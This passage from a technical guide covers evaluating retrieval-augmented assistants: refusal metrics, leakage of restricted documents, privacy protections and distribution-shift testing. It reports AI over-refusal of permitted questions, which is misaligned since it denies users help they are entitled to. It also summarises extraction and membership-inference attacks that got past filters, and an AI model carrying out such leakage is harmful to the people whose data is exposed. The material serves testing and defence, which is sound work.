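A test needs plenty of unanswerable questions to measure refusals, but real users may ask few of them. Suppose only 5% of employees' questions are unanswerable. The assistant is the same as before, so it still refuses 20% of answerable questions and 80% of unanswerable ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it wrongly refuses 190 of the 950 answerable ones and rightly refuses 40 of the other 50:

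$$\text{refusal precision} = \frac{40}{40 + 190} \approx 0.17$$

Refusal F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.29 and F1 for answering rises from 0.85 to 0.88, although only the mix of questions has changed. Refusal F1 scores from tests with different mixes therefore aren't comparable. Testers should report the false and missed refusal rates with their counts, and give the share of unanswerable questions beside any precision or F1 figure.

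Precision is still worth calculating for the expected traffic, because it describes what employees will experience. Here, about five in six refusals would be wrong, and employees might soon stop believing them. To get precision back to 63%, the employer would have to cut the false refusal rate from 20% to about 2.5%.

### Sorting the replies

Before counting anything, the tester has to decide which replies are refusals. These replies to "Can I exchange unused leave for pay?", which the handbook doesn't cover, show some of the difficulties:

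| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| "The documents don't cover this." | Refusal |
| "The documents explain how to book leave, but not whether you can exchange it." | Refusal with related information |
| "The documents don't cover this, but most employers allow it." | Answer |
| "Probably not, though I'm not certain." | Answer |
| "No, there is no such scheme." | Answer |
| "Which team do you work in?" | Clarifying question, but no reply to it would help |
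| Nothing | Failure, with its own count |

Under these labels, a reply counts as an answer if it gives the employee something to believe about the question. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts a reply as an answer if it discusses uncertainty and then answers anyway. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), the judge is prompted to check only whether the model says it can't answer from the context or admits that its knowledge is limited, so it could accept the reply about what most employers allow as a refusal.

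The reply "No, there is no such scheme" counts as an answer rather than a refusal, because a scheme could exist even if the handbook doesn't mention it. Thakur and colleagues found many replies like this in their Minecraft test. When they asked about copper horse armor, an item newer than the documents, one model replied that the item didn't exist and so would give no protection. Such denials made up 13.8% of replies to unanswerable questions after one round of retrieval. Counting them as refusals would have changed the study's findings on release date and extended reasoning, but not on retrieval.

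Partial answers are easier to score if the tester splits the question into parts. If an employee asks about the leave allowance and carry-over, and the retrieved text covers only the allowance, the system should answer the first part and refuse the second. Clarifying questions may need their own scorer. *MTRAG-UN* (2026) uses one for cases where the user's question lacks necessary details, and it judged 96.2% of 80 replies correctly.

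Empty replies can badly distort the results. In the test by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B correctly refused 16.2% of unanswerable questions and used up its searches without replying to another 54.8%. If the empty replies had counted as refusals, it would have scored 71%, well above the best model's 42.9%. Its rate of invented answers was low (26.1%, against 72.7% for GPT-5.4) mainly because it so often failed to reply.

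The tester should also check the sorting of replies against human labels. The judge used by Thakur and colleagues agreed with the majority of three annotators on 96% of 70 replies. In a trial run for *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) discovered that their classifier was failing without raising an error, and that its fallback would have marked every refusal as a wrong answer.

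### RefusalBench

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, start with questions that models can answer and introduce a defect into the question or its passages. There are six kinds of defect, which could appear in the handbook like this:

| Defect | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "How long is my leave?", when the text covers several kinds of leave |
| Contradiction | Two undated passages give 25 days and 22 days |
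| Missing information | An edit removes the notice period from the passage on booking |
| False premise | "Why did the employer abolish carry-over?", when the text allows five days |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for average leave across the company, and the text covers two employees |
| Request for an opinion or prediction | "Is 25 days generous?" |

The researchers wrote 176 instructions for introducing these defects, about ten for each kind at each of three strengths. At low strength, the defect is minor and a competent model should still answer. At medium strength, the model should refuse. At high strength, the defect is severe, often a logical paradox. Including low-strength questions allows the same test to measure false refusals.

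One half of the benchmark starts from 100 questions with a single passage each, and the other from 100 questions with ten passages each. Four models (Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro) wrote the altered versions. All four then checked every altered version against seven criteria, such as whether the alteration followed the instruction and had the intended strength. Only questions that all four approved entered the benchmark, which left 1,600 single-passage and 1,506 multi-passage questions.

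Each model therefore voted on questions it had written. On the single-passage version, models approved 91.0% of their own questions on average, compared with 82.1% of other models' questions, although Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter with its own. The unanimity rule stops one lenient model from admitting a bad question, but it can't catch an error that all four models make. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample of questions from the single-passage version and 88.3% of a sample from the other version. The four models also took the test they had written, and Claude 4 Sonnet judged the replies on the single-passage version.

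Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy when given one passage, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% when given several, where DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. In the single-passage test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused over 60% of the answerable questions. The answerable questions all contained a minor defect, and GPT-4o had answered the original versions correctly, so the defects caused these refusals. It would probably refuse far fewer ordinary questions. Other models had similar trade-offs, with a correlation of −0.78 between false and missed refusals.

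Refusal accuracy here requires a model to name the right defect, not just detect that something is wrong. GPT-4o detected nearly every serious defect but named the right kind only 54.1% of the time. Models often labeled other defects "missing information", especially ambiguity and the wrong level of detail. A model that scores 47.4% may therefore have refused many of the other 52.6% of questions for the wrong reason, rather than answered them.

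Naming the defect helps the employee decide what to do next. They can reword an ambiguous question, but they have to ask the personnel office about a missing rule. An employer who mainly fears wrong answers should look at missed refusals first. Anyone using the method for the handbook should change some of its labels, because it treats refusal as the right response to contradictions and false premises.

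### Results from 2026

Newer models still miss many refusals, but some combine a low false refusal rate with a fairly low missed refusal rate. These results are from the Minecraft test, with one round of retrieval and answers from memory allowed:

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 4.3% |
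| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with extended reasoning | 15.6% | 0.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly refused slightly more questions than Gemma 4 31B, but it wrongly refused five times as many. Another Gemma 4 model classified the replies, so the classifications may be biased towards the Gemma family.

Refusal also depends on the system's settings. With extended reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly refused only 4.0% of answerable questions, but its correct refusals dropped to 73.7%. Adding query rewriting and reranking to the search reduced correct refusals in all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tested. Passages that look more relevant may make a model more likely to answer. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first responded that it had no information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about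 Magma Cubes. An employer who improves the retriever should therefore rerun the refusal test.

Xie and colleagues tested search agents on 889 multi-step questions, each with one impossible step. In the handbook example, an employee might ask for the phone number of the manager who abolished carry-over, when no manager did. An agent was marked correct only if it declined to answer for the right reason. Qwen3.5-397B did best at 42.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 26.8% and GPT-5.4 25.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 38.5% when the impossible step came last but only 7.8% when it came in the middle, where later steps led it to carry on.

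When these models did refuse, they gave the right reason 84.7–98.4% of the time, so the main problem was answering or continuing to search when they should have stopped. Models had much more trouble naming defects in *RefusalBench*, perhaps because they had to choose among six codes rather than explain the problem in their own words. Xie and colleagues gave the models no instruction to refuse and switched off extended reasoning, so the models might do better in a well-configured product. Their test also has no answerable questions, so it can't detect false refusals.

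Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for CustomGPT.ai, compared its product with those of OpenAI and Google on 1,000 factual questions. For 18 of these, the uploaded documents lacked the answer. Over three runs, CustomGPT.ai answered 16.7% of those questions anyway, OpenAI answered 22.2% and Google answered 98.1%. With so few questions, only Google's difference from the other two is clear.

CustomGPT.ai also refused 289 times when the documents contained the answer, a false refusal rate of about 10%. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no sources, so making the model less cautious would be the wrong fix.

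### Refusals caused by harmful text

Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests, and harmful text in a retrieved passage can make them refuse a harmless question. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested two small models with three, five or seven passages per question. One question was about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain, and its passages included a fake medical certificate for euthanasia. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often when more of the passages were harmful, and most often when the question was about chemistry.

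Some of these refusals may have been correct. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied passages, and some questions came with only harmful passages, which may not have contained the answer. The study still counted every refusal of a harmless question as an error. A cleaner test would include a passage containing the answer in every prompt and vary only the other passages.

The employer could run such a test on the handbook's harassment policy, which might quote abusive messages as examples. It would ask "How do I report a threatening message?" once with the quotations in the retrieved text and once without. If the system refuses more often when the quotations are included, the harmful text is probably the cause.

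Maskey and colleagues reduced Llama's refusals of harmless questions to 4.3% by shifting its internal activations towards those it had when answering such questions. They chose the settings using part of the test set, so the true rate may be higher. Such a fix also needs testing on harmful requests, because it can make a model too compliant. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) warns that a model asked to translate extremist material may do so faithfully and even add to it.

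### Choosing how often to answer

Some systems give each answer a confidence score, which may come from the model's own rating or a separate predictor. The builder can set a cut-off and have the system refuse when the score falls below it. A higher cut-off reduces coverage, the share of questions answered, and should reduce risk, the share of answers that are wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes how to plot risk against coverage for every cut-off to produce a risk–coverage curve.

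Here are four points on an invented curve for the handbook assistant, using the same 100 questions. Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Wrong, answerable | Wrong, unanswerable | Risk | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 | 30 | 36% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 4 | 15 | 24% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 3 | 6 | 15% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 1 | 1 | 5% | 31 |

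The system should refuse the 30 questions that have no answer in the text, so full coverage isn't the goal. To choose a cut-off, the employer has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a false refusal. A wrong answer might lead someone to book a holiday they can't take, while a false refusal means they have to call the personnel office. Raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents 7 wrong answers and adds 17 false refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times (17/7) as much harm as a false refusal.

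If the employer decides that a wrong answer is three times as bad as a false refusal, the total penalty is three times the number of wrong answers plus the number of false refusals. From the top row down, the totals are 108, 62, 41 and 37, so a cut-off of 0.9 is best. But if only 5% of real questions are unanswerable, the totals per 100 questions become about 39, 31, 34 and 47, and the best cut-off is 0.5. The tester should therefore reweight the results to match the share of unanswerable questions expected in real use before choosing a cut-off.

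If confidence scores were accurate, the employer could use the rule given earlier, which sets the cut-off at 75% for a penalty of 3. But models often rate their confidence too high for this rule to work. In *RefusalBench*, models gave more than 73% of their responses the maximum confidence, with accuracy of only 40–69%. A cut-off can't separate the good answers from the bad ones within that group because they all have the same score.

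*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) compares a useful confidence score with a poor one on questions chosen to mislead the search. With the useful score, accuracy was 52.6% when the system answered every question, 62.0% when it answered 80% of them, and 78.0% when it answered half. Per 100 questions, the first 20 refusals removed about 17 wrong answers and 3 right ones, while the next 30 removed about 19 wrong and 11 right. The later refusals therefore lost about three times as many right answers for each error avoided. With a standard reranker's confidence score, refusing more questions hardly improved accuracy on the rest.

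Two systems with adjustable cut-offs can be compared by the area under their curves, where lower is better, or by their risk at a coverage the employer would use, such as 80%. A system that refuses only because of its prompt or training usually has a single point instead of a curve. For this case, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the other system's cut-off until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their risk. In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small predictors to judge whether an answer from memory and an answer from the documents were each likely to be right. Their adjustable system had a better curve than any of the prompt-based methods, though they tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

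A system can refuse more often and still give more correct answers. In one comparison in *MuninAI* (2026), adding search and checking tools to a research assistant reduced coverage (the share of questions it answered) from 84.4% to 62.8% and risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) from 51.8% to 10.4%. Multiplying coverage by accuracy gives about 41 correct answers per 100 questions without the tools and 56 with them.

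The penalty for a wrong answer can also change which product is the better choice, as it did for Systems A and B earlier. Do Rosario and colleagues scored Google's product above CustomGPT.ai's when the penalty was 1 point (0.916 to 0.840), but below it when the penalty was 9 (0.588 to 0.645). The reversal depends on their rule that answering any of the 18 questions not covered by the documents counts as an error, even if the answer is true. Without that rule, Google's product would still lead at a penalty of 9, by about 0.70 to 0.67.

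## Measuring what the system reveals about its documents

Suppose an ordinary employee asks the handbook assistant what their manager earns. The search finds the pay file, which only personnel staff may open, and the assistant replies, "Department managers are in salary band 7 (pay file)." The reply gets full marks for faithfulness, citation support and refusal correctness, because the pay file contains the answer and supports the cited claim, and none of those measures depends on who asked.

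### Four kinds of leakage

Research papers use "leakage" for several events. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented systems and found that few state which form of leakage they protect against. A tester needs to separate at least four forms, because they harm different people and need different measures.

| What the system discloses | Invented example | Who is harmed |
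|---|---|---|
| The wording of a restricted text | The assistant quotes a disciplinary report | The people in the report, or a publisher if the text is licensed |
| Its facts, in other words | "Your manager earns somewhere in the fifties" | The manager |
| A document's presence in the collection | A reply implies that there is an investigation file on a colleague | The colleague, even if the reply gives none of the contents |
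| Private data from the model's training | The assistant gives a stranger's phone number | The stranger, who may have no link to the employer |

Revealing that a document is in the collection can matter as much as revealing its contents. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical assistant whose replies suggest that its collection includes a named patient's record, which may be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

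Most research on protecting retrieval-augmented systems measures something other than what they reveal about their documents. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 118 papers by what their main experiment measured. Only 21 mainly tested whether protected content reached a user or whether someone could reconstruct it. Others tested, for example, whether an owner could later prove that someone had used a collection, which is useful evidence in a dispute but doesn't keep the collection secret.

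### Repeated text

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measure copying with ROUGE-L recall. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and a passage share in the same order, even with other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the passage:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{passage words repeated in the same order}}{\text{all words in the passage}}$$

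An answer that repeats 60 words of an 80-word passage has a recall of 0.75. A query counts as a leak if its answer has a recall above 0.5 for any passage retrieved for it, so 30 leaks in 200 test queries give a leak rate of 15%. F1 is a poor substitute for recall because it falls when the answer contains other text. A 400-word answer that includes the whole 80-word passage has a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.33.

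The leak rate doesn't show whether the queries exposed 30 passages or the same passage 30 times. Zhang and colleagues therefore also count the different passages leaked over *N* queries, and divide by the most that *N* queries could expose when each retrieves *k* passages:

$$\text{cumulative leakage} = \frac{\text{different passages leaked}}{k \times N}$$

If 200 queries with *k* = 3 leak 90 different passages, cumulative leakage is 90/(200 × 3), or 15%. The tester should also report the share of the whole collection that leaked, which is closer to what the employer stands to lose. Ninety passages would be 30% of a handbook with 300 passages but 0.18% of a collection with 50,000.

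The share exposed also depends on how many queries the test uses. In one extended run, coverage rose from 30.4% after 500 queries to 62.7% after 2,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. A short test is poor evidence of how much a user could expose by asking thousands of questions.

Both formulas treat every passage as secret. The handbook assistant is supposed to quote passage 41 to employees who ask about leave, so its tester should count only passages that the person asking is not allowed to read.

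### Facts in other words

Suppose the pay file says, "Department managers are in salary band 7, which runs from 52,000 to 61,000 a year." The reply "Your manager earns somewhere in the fifties" discloses roughly what the manager earns, but its ROUGE-L recall is only about 0.07 because it shares just one of the sentence's 15 words, "in".

Comparing embeddings doesn't reliably fix this. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) gives the example of a record in which patients received "500mg twice daily" and an answer that gives the dose as 1g per day. Their similarity score is below 0.4, although the daily dose is the same.

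Liu and colleagues tested how much information a system can reveal despite a copying filter. They took 192 encyclopedia and scientific documents, wrote three questions about hidden facts in each, and added a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. The filter reduced copying of 20-token stretches to zero. But a program that asked up to three questions, adapting each to the previous replies, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system using Qwen3-8B. It had recovered only 3.3% after one question, so a single-question test would have made the filter look almost completely effective.

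Searching the answers for the exact fact is also too lenient. In the same study, this method caught only 51.8% of the cases where people judged that the answer revealed the content. *Contextual Candour* (2026) instead uses an LLM judge that counts exact, paraphrased and approximate disclosures, and checks the main results with a judge from another model family. As with faithfulness, the tester should also compare the judge's decisions with human labels.

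### Whether a document is in the collection

To measure whether a system reveals which documents are in its collection, a tester takes some documents from the collection and some similar ones from outside it. A detection method then scores each document using only the system's replies. The true positive rate is the share of collection documents the method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of outside documents it flags.

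AUROC averages a method's performance over every cut-off, which can hide serious harm. Suppose a method identifies 20 of 100 documents with certainty and ranks the other 80 no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the documents are patient records, though, the method has exposed 20 patients with no false positives.

Results from Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *E-MIA*, show that the two measures can rank methods differently. These are two older methods that the paper used for comparison, tested on a collection of medical papers with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

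| | AUROC | True positives at 5% false positives | True positives at 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.915 | 87.7% | 20.8% |
| Method B | 0.829 | 54.6% | 37.7% |

The test used 1,000 documents from the collection and 1,000 from outside it. When five outside documents may be wrongly flagged, Method A finds 208 of the collection's documents and Method B finds 377, although A has the higher AUROC. The strictest column is the least certain because it depends on the five highest-scoring outside documents.

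A low false positive rate matters most when few candidate documents are in the collection, because wrong flags can then outnumber correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are in the collection, Method A at the 5% rate would correctly flag about 88 and wrongly flag 495. Method B at the 0.5% rate would correctly flag about 38 and wrongly flag 50. For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) uses the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as its main measure and also reports the area under the curve.

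A poor detection rate may also mean only that the method was weak. On the same system, the strongest method in Guan and colleagues' comparison found 83.7% of the documents at the 0.5% rate.

### A permission test for the handbook assistant

For most employers, the main risk is that the system reveals something to an employee from a file they aren't allowed to open. To test for this, a tester copies the collection and adds invented facts to the restricted files in the copy. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses three kinds of marked text: random strings, false facts and strings of rare words. A random string is easy to find in an answer but detects only exact copying. A false fact, such as a 3,417 allowance for a job that doesn't exist, can also detect paraphrasing, and the model can't have learned it in training.

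The tester then asks the same questions from accounts with different rights. Here are invented results for 50 planted facts:

| Who asks | Search returned the passage | Prompt contained the passage | Answer disclosed the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel staff, who may see it | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Other employees, who may not | 45 | 10 | 4 |

The leak rate is 4/50, or 8%. In another six cases, the restricted passage reached the model, and the fact stayed out of the answer only because the model withheld it. These are also faults, because a differently worded question might have brought the fact out.

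Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found that models' own discretion gives private information little protection. They gave 22 models documents with private fields, such as passport numbers, and asked for one of the fields. With a basic prompt, without the protective instructions tried later, GPT-5 withheld the value 12.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld it 6.6% of the time. The models had no way to know whether the person asking was entitled to the information, so these figures don't show that the models would ignore an explicit permission rule.

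Agents that choose their own searches have a related weakness. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), recent models often failed to recognise that a document was restricted before opening it. When given a checklist of what to verify, they followed access rules in 97.2–100% of restricted tasks.

A leak rate needs a measure of usefulness beside it, since an assistant that refuses everyone never leaks. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, combines the two. *P* is one minus the leak rate, and *U* is the share of permitted requests that the system answers correctly:

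$$F_1 = \frac{2PU}{P + U} = \frac{2 \times 0.92 \times 0.80}{0.92 + 0.80} \approx 0.86$$

An assistant that refused everyone would have *P* = 1 and *U* = 0, for a score of 0.

In the same benchmark, systems that did not leak a secret had often failed to retrieve it. One keyword search missed the protected material in its top ten results for 76.7% of 73 forbidden questions. The tester can allow for this by dividing the number of leaked facts by the number that the assistant gave to personnel staff. If the four leaked facts are among the 40 it gave them, the leak rate becomes 10%. For an assistant that gave them only 8 of the 50 facts, four leaks would mean a rate of 50%.

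The list of who may see what must come from outside the system under test. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) points out that a test will always find zero leaks if it defines a leak using the same table as the permission check. In the paper's prototype, omitting one field exposed personnel policy to sales agents in most queries, even though every permission check passed. The handbook tester should get the list from the personnel office.

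Evaluations should separately test what happens when permission labels are missing. Liu and colleagues removed the labels from 12.5% of documents in a system that let unlabelled documents through, and the system again copied protected text word for word in 9.4–12.5% of cases.

Finally, the tester should mix the replies that ordinary employees got about restricted facts with replies about facts that appear nowhere in the collection. If readers can tell the two kinds apart better than chance, the assistant is disclosing which files exist.

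### Where to apply the permissions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways to enforce permissions. The system can store access rights with each passage and search only the passages the user may see, keep separate collections for different groups, or search everything and remove restricted passages from the results. According to the book, the third method is insufficient on its own because a single faulty filter would let restricted text reach the model.

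The evidence mostly supports searching only permitted material. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tests assistants that remember past sessions, a search that ignored permissions put forbidden items in 82% of 100,000 prompts. Checking permissions before ranking kept them out of all 200,000 prompts tested. It also found more of the permitted material, probably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

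A filter after the search also kept every forbidden item out of the prompts in that study. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, cite a result by Namboothiri in which search followed by filtering exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Exposure may have been measured before the filter in one study and after it in the other, which is why the handbook table has separate columns for the search and the prompt.

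### Which components drive leakage

Zhang and colleagues ran six published extraction methods against systems built on different models and document collections. Cumulative leakage was close to the share of queries that made the model repeat a passage multiplied by the variety of passages that the queries retrieved. On a collection of corporate emails, one method retrieved about 83–87% of the possible variety whichever model wrote the answers. But Gemini 3 Flash repeated passages for 88.5% of the queries and DeepSeek-V3 for 0.2%, so cumulative leakage was 72.3% with Gemini and 0.1% with DeepSeek.

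With another method, DeepSeek-V3 repeated passages for 97.3% of the queries, while Gemini did so for 61.0%, so DeepSeek-V3 was not the safer model in general. A tester who uses only one method could easily approve a system that leaks badly.

Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.58. Moon and colleagues found a similar pattern within one model family, Qwen3-VL. From the 4-billion-parameter version to the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy on permitted tasks rose from 58.6% to 76.6%, while the share of private values withheld fell from 30.8% to 9.4%.

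Query rewriting made leakage easier because the search returned a wider variety of passages, even for poorly chosen queries. Adding a reranker made no clear difference. Summarising the passages before passing them to the model reduced leakage substantially but also reduced faithfulness. Across the configurations, more faithful systems leaked more. This is only a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because a model that keeps close to its passages is more likely to repeat them. An employer who improves faithfulness should therefore run the leakage test again.

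Filters worked well only against existing attacks. A filter that screened incoming questions cut cumulative leakage to below 1% for five of the six attacks. The researchers then devised two new attacks, which raised leakage to as much as 59.6% despite the filter, and 30.0% when a second filter checked the answers.

### Long conversations and training data

In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) studied private data from a model's training. They held ten-turn conversations with three open models whose training data included a public archive of emails from the company Enron. The system searched only Wikipedia, so the search could not supply the email addresses and phone numbers they were looking for.

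A detail counted as disclosed only if it was real, new to the conversation and absent from everything the model had just received. In the main experiment, the last condition removed 29–53% of the raw matches because the model could have copied them from its input. Without that condition, an audit would have greatly overstated what the models revealed from training.

When the system kept the conversation history, disclosure was 3.6 to 4.9 times as high as when it cleared the history after each turn. For the smallest model, the average rose from 0.13 disclosed details per conversation to 0.64. Keeping only one previous turn produced the whole increase, so shortening the history doesn't help unless the system removes all of it.

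Retrieval reduced disclosure by 26–38% with the full history and by 74–83% without it. But without the history, random passages of the same length reduced disclosure nearly as much. The extra text seems to have made the models less likely to reproduce what they had memorised, which is a weak basis for claiming that retrieval protects privacy.

The models are old and were not trained as chat assistants. Some matches may be guesses, since company addresses follow a pattern, but excluding every address a model could have built from visible names still left a ratio of 3.6 to 4.4. An employer can't repeat the experiment on a commercial model with undisclosed training data, but it can run the permission test as multi-turn conversations.

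### Formal limits on a document's influence

The measures so far record what particular tests extracted. Differential privacy instead limits what any test could learn. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections that differ by one document, and *M* the system, whose replies must be partly random. For any set of replies *S*, the definition requires

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

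A small ε means that adding or removing one document hardly changes the replies, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose δ is 0 and the assistant would mention a merger in 1% of its replies if the collection had no merger plan. With ε = 1, adding the plan can raise this to at most 2.7%. With ε = 5, the limit is above 100%, so it no longer restricts how often the assistant mentions the merger.

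Arzanipour and colleagues describe adding random noise to each document's relevance score before the retriever picks the top *k*. The noise alone can't provide the guarantee, because a retriever never returns a document that isn't in its collection. If it returns the merger plan in 30% of runs when the plan is present and never when it is absent, δ must be at least 0.3. The protection also has to cover what the model does with the text. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extracts frequent keywords under the privacy limit and gives the model only those keywords for its final answer.

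Each reply also uses up some of the allowance. *Private-RAG* (2025) sets a total allowance for a series of queries. According to Liu and colleagues, it keeps ε near 10 over hundreds of queries by permanently withdrawing each document once that document's own allowance is used up. In a handbook, the passages employees need most often would be withdrawn first.

### What protection costs

*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) gives figures for one differentially private method on the Enron emails. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

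| System | Perplexity | Leaks found |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 3.31 | 0 |
| Retrieval, no protection | 2.87 | 13 |
| Retrieval, ε = 1 | 42.17 | 0 |
| Retrieval, ε = 5 | 4.22 | 0 |
| Retrieval, ε = 10 | 2.96 | 0 |
| Retrieval, ε = 20 | 2.83 | 2 |

At ε = 1 and ε = 5, the protected system did worse than the model with no documents, so retrieval gave no benefit. At ε = 10, the text was nearly as good as without protection and the test found no leaks, but the formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless at that setting. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and newer models may lose less quality. The conflict between privacy and usefulness will remain, because an assistant that answers from one passage has to let that passage change its reply.

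Informal protections also make systems less useful. In results collected by Liu and colleagues, discarding passages whose embeddings were too far from the question reduced copying but cut an answer-quality score from 0.39 to 0.13. Removing names and other identifying details lowered recall at *k* by up to 35%. Moon and colleagues found that protective instructions in the prompt reduced leakage but also made models fail more of the tasks that needed the private data. Replacing each private value with a code before passing the text to the model, then having software fill in the real value afterwards, largely avoided both the leakage and the task failures. This works for a payroll task, but not when someone entitled to see the value needs to read it in the answer.

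Permission filters avoid most of this drawback, since they remove only what the user had no right to see. They can't stop a user with access from copying text, which is the main worry for a publisher whose subscribers may search a licensed collection but not reproduce it. Liu and colleagues classified 118 papers, of which only 16 tested against such a user.

The scoring method can also make a protection appear to harm answer quality more than it does. When Liu and colleagues told models to answer in their own words, token F1 on ordinary questions fell by 4 to 8 points. But token F1 is lower for long answers, even correct ones. With no change in protection, Qwen3-8B scored 18.9 when it answered freely and 46.8 when the prompt asked for short answers. To measure the real loss in quality, a tester should have a judge model or a person grade the answers with and without the protection.

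## Testing with changed questions, documents and retrieval

A test result describes one set of questions, one copy of the documents and one version of the system. All three change after release, and the scores may not hold. Such a difference between the test and later use is a distribution shift. The handbook assistant could meet at least these:

| Change | Handbook example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
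| New wording | "Can I roll over my hols?" | The same answer |
| New language | An employee asks in Polish | The same answer, in Polish |
| New subject | Staff start asking about a new pension plan | Needs new questions and labels |
| Revised document | The carry-over limit drops from five days to three | The new answer |
| Outdated document | Last year's edition stays in the collection | The same answer |
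| Near-identical document | The employer adds another office's handbook, which gives 23 days | The same answer |
| Conflicting passage | A new managers' guide gives a different notice period | Both rules, with their sources |
| Misleading passage | A staff newsletter jokes that leave is unlimited | The same answer |
| Worse retrieval | Passage 43 drops out of the top three | The leave allowance, but a refusal on carry-over |
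| Replaced model or retriever | The provider withdraws the old model | The same answer |

### Changes that should alter the answer and changes that should not

*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) builds a test method on this distinction, using 11 kinds of change to the documents. If someone reformats an irrelevant document, the answer should stay the same. If a fact changes, the answer should change with it, and if the evidence disappears, the system should express uncertainty or decline to answer. The tester compares the replies before and after the change, and so can find faults without a reference answer.

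A test needs some changes that should alter the answer and some that should not, because an assistant that ignores its passages and answers from memory will pass every test in which the answer should stay the same, and one that repeats whatever the top passage contains will pass every test in which the answer should change. The tester should therefore report the rate of missed updates separately from the rate of unwanted changes. Suppose a new edition of the handbook changes the correct answers to 40 test questions and leaves the answers to another 100 the same. If the assistant keeps the old answer to 6 of the 40 and changes its answer to 7 of the 100, it has missed 15% of the updates and made unwanted changes to 7% of the other answers.

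A person should also check the altered questions, because a program can change their meaning when it rewords them. If it turns "Can I carry over leave?" into "Can I carry over sick leave?", a different answer isn't a fault.

### One change at a time

The procedure resembles the earlier tests of source use, but it covers every measure:

1. Run the frozen questions twice with nothing changed, to learn how much the results vary by themselves.
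2. Make one change. A tester who installs a new model and a new edition of the handbook together can't tell which of them caused a drop.
3. Check the right response to each question again, because the change may have altered it.
4. Run the same questions and recompute recall at *k*, accuracy, faithfulness, citation support, both refusal rates and the leak rate.
5. Compare the two runs question by question. Report the drop in each measure and the result for the worst group of questions.

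Using the same questions in both runs makes the comparison more precise. Let *b* be the number of questions that go from right to wrong, *c* the number that go from wrong to right, and *n* the total:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{b - c}{n} \qquad \text{95\% margin} \approx \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose accuracy on the same 200 questions falls from 85% to 78%, with 24 answers getting worse and 10 getting better. The drop is 7 points with a margin of error of 5.6, so it is probably real. With two separate sets of 200 questions, the margin would be 7.6 points, and the same drop could be due to chance.

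### Steady accuracy, twice as many missed refusals

In this invented example, the employer rewrites the chapter on leave, keeping every rule but adding remarks on related subjects, such as "Talk to your manager about exchanging leave." The test has 140 answerable and 60 unanswerable questions, and the tester confirms that the revision changed none of these labels.

| | Old edition | New edition |
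|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 112 of 140 (80%) | 112 of 140 (80%) |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 14 | 18 |
| False refusals | 14 of 140 (10%) | 10 of 140 (7%) |
| Missed refusals | 6 of 60 (10%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Supported claims | 376 of 400 (94%) | 387 of 430 (90%) |

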